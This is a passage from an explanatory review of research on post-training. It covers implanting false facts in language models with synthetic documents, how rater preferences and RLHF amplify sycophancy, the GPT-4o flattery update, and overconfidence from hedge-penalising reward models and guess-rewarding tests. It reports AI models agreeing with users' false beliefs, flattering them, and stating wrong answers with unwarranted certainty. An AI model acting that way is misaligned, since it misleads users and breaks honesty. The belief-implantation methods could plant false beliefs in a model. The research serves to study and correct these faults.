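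The researchers tested what they call belief depth in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the false claim in other tasks. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Second, they checked whether the claim survived a challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another AI model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they checked whether the model's internal states represented the claim the same way they represent true statements.

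Most implanted facts passed the first two tests. Models often supported them with details from the synthetic documents. In a separate experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, allowing up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before the answer did not consistently weaken the false claims. The inverse cube law was less stable. The model used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

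One successful probe is not enough to show that a model represents a claim as true. For most facts, an ordinary truth probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But it often did the same when the researchers only asserted the claim in the prompt, without any training, and models prompted this way frequently abandoned the claim when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and searched for a single direction that separated false facts from true ones in subjects left out of the probe's training. The probe detected most of the false facts, but none of those about events after the training data ended. It may have picked up a side effect of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so a detected false fact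 might still work like a true one in other respects.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant claim placed before each document. When asked simple questions about claims absent from training, the model adopted the claim as its own knowledge in 86% of answers, up from 9% before fine-tuning. When challenged, these claims were abandoned more readily than facts implanted by separate training.

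Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's internal states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model read a false claim in the tag, but rarely when the trained model did. They also rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning the tag. This raised several scores, but the scores became harder to trust because the model had been rewarded for passing much the same test that the researchers used to measure belief.

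Implanting facts one at a time also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained on thousands of claims kept most of that ability.

### How this compares with ratings

Ratings give a model far less information about a fact than synthetic documents do. A document can falsely state that Bush was in his first term in 2006, explain why the 2004 election was postponed and describe what followed. Training then adjusts the model to predict all of it. If raters prefer the answer "first term", training makes that answer more likely, but the preference pair doesn't remove what the model has learned about the 2004 election. The model might then answer "first term" and still correctly name the 2004 winner when asked next.

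Comparisons between training stages fit this expectation, although none tested a false fact that raters had favoured. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well versions of OLMo 2 recalled information from their prompts. Failures in 400 attempts fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. A probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at SFT and then levelled off. *Value Drifts* (2025) found a similar pattern for opinions on subjects such as abortion. SFT set the model's stances, and later preference training barely changed them, even when it used a dataset of human choices.

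Reward training can also change a model's answers drastically while its internal states still carry information about the truth. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that some models began giving the same verdict on every question after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. However, a probe fixed before the training still found evidence of the correct verdict in their internal states. The paper also cites Nabi (2026), where reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction without making a newly fitted probe less accurate. Researchers who fit a new probe after each training stage could therefore miss a change in how the model represents truth.

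Improvements can follow the same pattern. Meta built Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B from the same base model but updated the post-training for the newer one. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Llama 3.3 agreed with users' false claims roughly one-tenth as often, while the internal components that register an error hardly changed. Because Meta revised the whole post-training process, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human ratings.

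Small changes at the preference stage also do not prove that ratings leave representations of facts intact. Preference training usually comes after SFT has made the largest changes, and ordinary preference data rarely favour the same false claim thousands of times. Data might do so if a government prescribed the answer. To test the effect directly, researchers could train an SFT model on many preference pairs that favour a plausible falsehood, then apply the tests that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts.

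## How does a rater's liking for agreement become a model's habit?

Raters sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with the user. If training strengthens that preference, the model becomes sycophantic, agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when the belief is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in all five AI assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often repeated a user's misattribution, so a sycophantic answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

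### What raters' choices reward

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature:

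P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in scores split into named parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out of its training data, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was slight.

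Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human verdicts about 92% and 93% of the time. The table shows how often the chosen answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The last column gives the gap for false or refuted claims about moral and personal matters.

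| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But a reward model could still learn from such data to score agreement itself highly, even when the user is wrong.

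### Convincing wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a well-written falsehood could beat a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three answers to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

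The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences, scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. This is partly because the unexplained correction offered so little. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest group of misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

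Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not search the web, and they were judging someone else's stated belief, so their mistakes are better evidence that people have trouble recognising a persuasive falsehood than that they like to hear agreement. An ordinary sycophantic answer would also be less persuasive than the best of 4,096.

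### How training amplifies a slight preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if it does not. By the RLHF formula given earlier, training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(βr), then divides by a total, Z, which equals the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers. The new rate of agreement is therefore the average of A × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of A, gives

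change in agreement = covariance of A and exp(βr) / Z

All averages are over the starting model's answers. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and Z is always positive. Agreement with the false belief therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a larger exp(βr) on average than the others.

Since A is either 1 or 0, the formula can be written as

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

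Here p is the old rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among the others.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, the Bradley-Terry gap between them is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With a correction's score set to 0 and β = 1, m₀ is 1, m₁ is 1.5 and Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, to 39%. At β = 5, m₁ is about 7.6 and agreement rises to about 76%, which is higher than the 60% of raters who preferred the agreeing answer.

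The same training process can also make a model agree less. If 60% of raters preferred the correction, training at β = 5 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 5%.

Under weak pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of the others)

The direction then depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact value of 9.1.

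Under strong pressure, training can make a model agree more often even when agreeing answers score lower on average, because a few of them score very high. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten scores 3, perhaps because it argues unusually well. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, and training under weaker pressure (β = 0.5) lowers agreement from 30% to 26%. Under stronger pressure (β = 3), the rare high-scoring answers dominate and agreement rises to about 95%. A developer who compared only average scores would have expected training to make the model less sycophantic.

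### Why a firm model changes less

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. With the same 60% preference, the second model's agreement rate would rise to 1.5% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 5. A model that gives the correct answer whatever the user believes produces few agreeing answers for training to strengthen.

A model that strongly favors an answer when nobody disputes it can still change it when a user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to measure these two tendencies separately. They measured the lead, which is how far the model's log-probability for the correct option exceeded that for a wrong one. They then added a suggestion of the wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the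 push, which is how much the lead shrank. The model can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

In a second test, the user objected after the model had answered. When the objection named another option, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A large lead on the plain question therefore does not guarantee a low rate of agreement in conversation, which is the rate used in the formula by Shapira and colleagues.

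### From raters' bias to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other does not. Shapira and colleagues define rater bias as the average, over such pairs, of the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

bias = average of ln( P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(other answer preferred) )

If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce raters' preferences exactly, this bias equals the difference in average reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that don't. The average uses log-odds instead of votes, so a few agreeing answers that raters reject almost unanimously can outweigh many that win narrowly. Raters could then prefer agreement in most comparisons, and a reward model trained on their choices could still score it lower on average.

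Real preferences may not fit the model exactly, for instance if they are circular. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap still favours agreement if the bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit. If all the real and predicted shares lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by an average of 2 percentage points, the error can reduce the gap by at most 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. A uniform 60% preference for agreement gives a bias of 0.405, so the gap would still favour agreement.

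A bias toward agreement favours whatever the user believes, so it need not favour one side of an issue. Raters might choose the agreeing answer both when one user calls a policy a success and when another calls it a failure. Adding prompts from both sides would then teach the reward model to favour agreement with either side.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This fits the results for invalid moral claims, where the preference for agreement was strongest among Chatbot Arena's users, who voted on answers to their own prompts. But across all claims, the preference was slightly stronger among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were told to choose as if they had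 written the requests. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so comparing them can't show whether shared misconceptions are important.

### Testing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to a previous answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. The answers that supported the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

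Some of the gap may come from style, because an instruction to support the user probably also makes an answer more encouraging. Also, not all the prompts contained a clear misconception. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As the theorem predicts, when N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less sycophantic on the other prompts.

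Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects of this kind in Claude. Using Claude 2's reward model to select among up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their misattributions. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeated misattributions became more common, as did feedback that flattered users about their own work. The researchers also used the reward model to select from 4,096 answers by a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still supported the user, whereas a perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

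### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

In the worked example, the penalty λ is 0.405 at any β. It exactly cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. The paper proves that this is the smallest correction that prevents an increase. Of all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, it produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. A developer who wanted a rate below 30% would need a larger penalty or a better starting model.

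Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Both versions need a way to recognise these prompts and a reliable way to detect agreement. If a developer penalised agreement with true beliefs by mistake, the model would learn to contradict users who are right. Under strong optimisation, the model could also learn to give answers that support the user without triggering the detector.

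Shapira and colleagues did not test their minimal penalty, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) had already tried a similar one. It used a probe on a reward model's internal states to score each answer for sycophancy, then combined that score with the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

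### How much starts before preference training?

The theorem explains how preference training can increase sycophancy, but not where the starting rate of 30% comes from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three models with openly documented recipes. In their factual test, a user disputed the model's answer with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cited a source. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

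| Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training reduced this behaviour in two of the three models. The researchers also tested whether models echoed users' opinions and whether they flattered or validated people who asked for advice. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. SFT had already raised agreement with users' opinions from about 72% to between 80% and 92%. In OLMo 3, the largest later increase in that test, from 82% to 94%, came after preference training, when developers trained the model with automatically checked rewards.

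These results make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in the three models. They are weaker evidence about paid raters, because developers who rely more on human choices could see a different result. SFT can also pass on raters' preferences indirectly, because other models write much of the SFT data and many of those models have already been trained on preferences. Sharma and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning should have removed sycophancy, whatever its source, if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

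Yao and colleagues found that different kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. In their tests of 13 versions of open models, a claim placed before the question influenced even base models, and it had more influence when it came from a professor than from an unreliable person. When a user merely objected to an answer, base models mostly kept it, but every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

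This seems to conflict with the high base-model rates in the table, but the tests used different kinds of objections. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that offered reasons and sources, which a base model may treat like any other claim in its prompt, while the objection used by Yao and colleagues gave no reason.

A model can also learn sycophancy without human preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges reward a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for values such as empathy and social harmony. They had searched for values likely to make a judge favour agreement. Instructions that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Replacing human raters with AI judges therefore doesn't guarantee less sycophancy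 if the judges' instructions reward a pleasant tone.

### Users' thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By 27 April, the company had seen that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

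OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

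A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, who may hold the mistaken belief. That person usually reacts to a single answer and has no guide to follow. A paid rater judges somebody else's prompt and may have instructions to mark down flattery. OpenAI did not say where its primary reward came from. The episode is therefore evidence that users' feedback can favour agreement, but it does not show that paid raters caused the problem or that their judgements had been preventing it.

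A developer can make a model sycophantic without any change in the raters' judgements by adding a second reward based on users' feedback. In an invented example, 60% of paid raters prefer a correction, which gives agreement a reward of −0.405 relative to correction. Users' feedback corresponds to a 75% preference for agreement, or a reward of +1.10. If training uses only the raters' reward, a model that starts at 30% agreement falls to about 5% at β = 5. If training weights the two rewards equally, agreement rises to about 71%. Agreement rises above its starting level once users' feedback has more than about 27% of the weight.

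User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the company's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update. The users' reactions were a poor check on a model trained partly to please users, because if users prefer agreement, a more agreeable model would score better in both training and the test.

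OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI reported a large drop in sycophancy with GPT-5, released in August 2025. The system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of conversations. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the change welcome but says that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

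An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures that Anthropic published in 2026 and the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, subjects where there is often no agreed fact to set against the user's view. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree and whether its praise was in proportion to merit, so these percentages do not measure how often Claude endorsed a false claim.

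A comparison across developers is less encouraging. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study that repeated 50 well-known tests on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users. This need not contradict the developers' figures, because the tests were different and one company's models can improve while the tendency grows across the industry.

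Memory features may also make a model more likely to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts that invited inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. The models' weights were the same in every condition, so a test without personal context can underestimate how often a model agrees with its regular users.

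## Why do post-trained models often sound surer than they should?

A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies. Researchers have traced the problem partly to raters, who tend to reject hedged answers, and partly to tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right.

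| Model | Confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| A | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| B | 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| B | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Model A is well calibrated. Model B is just as accurate overall, but it is 90% confident on 80 questions and gets only 75% of them right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each confidence group's share of the questions. It is 0 for model A and 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12 for model B.

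A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. A third model that was 70% confident on every question and got 70 right would also have an ECE of 0, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.74 for model A, 0.60 for model B and 0.5 for the third model.

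Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its probabilities or from its words. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability the model gives to each option. They can also ask the model how sure it is, or look for phrases such as "I'm certain". The two measures can disagree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, without hedging any of them. The variation in its answers, however, suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates.

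### Before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) provides the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

Pretraining encourages calibration because it minimises the average of −ln(probability) over the training text. As with the reward model, that average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed shares. If a model gives too much probability to a whole group of sentences, scaling that probability down lowers the average, so training tends to remove the excess.

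A calibrated base model can still state falsehoods and sound too sure of them, even though its probabilities are accurate. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When it draws a date at random from many unlikely ones, its answer looks just as definite as a correct statement of Einstein's birthday.

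RLHF optimises reward instead of prediction, so it can turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes another cause, independent of raters' tastes. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the tokens in well-scored answers. Because a model's internal states are often similar across prompts, making a token more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others. The model generates likely tokens most often, so training tends to strengthen preferences the model already had. This makes the model more confident, but not necessarily overconfident, since its accuracy may rise too.

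The GPT-4 result covers one model from 2023 and measures the model's probabilities, not its wording. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on current closed models because developers rarely release the base versions. Experiments on smaller open models have given mixed results.

### How raters treat hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic express confidence in words. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty or explain their reasoning. They distinguished hedged answers ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"), emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and plain statements. Emphatic answers were correct 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The wording carried some information, but a user who took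 "I'm certain" literally would have been misled almost half the time.

The researchers then compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT versions hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, while the RLHF version did the opposite. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and final versions.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. Emphatic wording appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so raters did not favour it. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

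These counts do not show that raters disliked hedging itself, because the hedged texts may also have been less accurate or less informative. In that case, rejecting them would often have been right. But a reward model trained on such choices could learn to give hedged answers lower scores even when they are correct.

The public reward model penalised hedges heavily. Zhou and colleagues had it score different wordings of short replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. If the 9% difference in the human data means a split of about 54.5% to 45.5%, the gap would be only 0.18.

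Under the RLHF formula at β = 1, a model that hedged half of its answers before training would hedge about 45% of them after training with the smaller gap and 0.3% with the larger one. The reward model may have penalised hedges so heavily because the test replies were so short, whereas a hedge in a full-length answer is one feature among many.

Removing hedges is enough to make a model's answers sound certain, even without emphatic wording. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on both emphatic and plain openings about 90% of the time, but on hedged ones only about 10%.

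Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In another experiment, participants received feedback over 50 questions. In the first 20, one group saw five emphatic wrong answers, and another saw five hedged correct answers. For the last 30, the wording was again a reliable guide to correctness. The first group judged 86% of these answers correctly, and the second group 98%.

Instructing raters to reward honest uncertainty can make a model hedge too much, as may have happened with InstructGPT. Without such instructions, an assertive tone can also help a response by hiding its errors from raters.

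### Reward models that favour high confidence scores

Some developers ask models to state their confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to such scores. They took pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

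Raters probably did not teach the reward models this preference directly, because ordinary preference data rarely contain confidence scores. The models must have generalised from something else, such as a preference for confident wording or the association between high numbers and good ratings elsewhere in their training text.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first continues training the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached. It minimises the average of

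−ln σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − ln σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

The reward model learns to favour high confidence in answers that raters chose and low confidence in those they rejected. This correction requires no new labels, but if raters chose a persuasive falsehood, the reward model would learn to favour high confidence in it.

The second correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts each score during reinforcement learning:

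corrected reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average comes from recent answers, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 20% adds 0.6.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

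| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| RLHF without confidence requests | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| RLHF with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Same, with corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Same, with adjusted scores | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons between the SFT model and the version trained without confidence requests. For Mistral 7B, it rose slightly in most comparisons. A model can state higher confidence and still have a lower ECE if its accuracy rises faster, as the second row of the table suggests.

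The third row is stronger evidence that the reward model contributes to overconfidence. When training included requests for a confidence score, the reward model's bias could affect the score directly. If the trained model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 99.7%. It had apparently learned to state near-total confidence on almost every question, and its AUC was close to chance.

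Both corrections lowered the ECE without significantly reducing accuracy, and general conversation scores stayed about the same. They did less to help users find the wrong answers. On the science question set SciQ, Mistral 7B with the corrected reward model reached an ECE of 0.011, but its AUC was 0.509. Like the third model in the opening example, it stated about the right confidence on average, but its confidence barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

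### Calibration after sycophancy training

If a model learns to agree with false claims, its confidence might become less reliable too. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. During training, the model received a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo then measured calibration from the model's probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

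Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. ECE was 0.097 before fine-tuning and 0.103 after, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). A control model trained on correct trivia answers scored 0.099. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since Qwen3-8B tended not to adopt the planted answers. The reward also targeted the model's wording, which could have become more confident without much change in the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. The paper describes the starting model both as a raw pretrained model and as instruction-tuned, so the experiment is not a clean test of what post-training does to a base model.

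Sahoo repaired much of the miscalibration afterwards. A correction fitted on 200 questions with known answers reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 on the other 800. The same method reduced the starting model's ECE only to 0.060. Developers can therefore improve a model's probabilities without retraining it, at least on similar questions, but the correction does not change how sure the model's sentences sound.

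### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. If a model were asked for 1,000 birthdays it had no information about, guessing every time would earn it about three points and produce about 997 false dates.

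The researchers reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guidelines, such an answer could still score lower than one with some false claims.

Test scores affect training indirectly, because developers use them to compare versions of a model and choose training methods. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks can directly apply the same incentive to guess if a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero.

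Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence, while declining always scores 0. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

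| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 10% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (usual grading) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not be enough, because guessing would still raise a model's score on all the others. It calls for changing how the main tests are scored.

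### Separating the two explanations

Raters and tests could both contribute to overconfidence, but they probably affect different behaviour. A test that grades only the final answer gives "I think it's Nouakchott" the same point as "It's Nouakchott", so it discourages declining to answer but not hedging. Raters who dislike hedges discourage both hedges such as "I think" and admissions of ignorance. Raters are therefore the more likely cause if a model drops its hedges but still declines questions it cannot answer, while test scoring is the more likely cause if it keeps its hedges but almost never declines.

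A controlled experiment could start with one SFT model and separately vary how often hedged answers win in the preference data and whether automatic rewards give credit for "I don't know". Existing comparisons change too many things at once. The GPT-3 family's switch from hedged to emphatic wording appeared with RLHF, which fits the explanation based on ratings. But OLMo 3 7B declined far more biography requests after preference training and reinforcement learning than it had after SFT, so neither method necessarily makes a model less willing to decline.

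### How often models guess in late 2026

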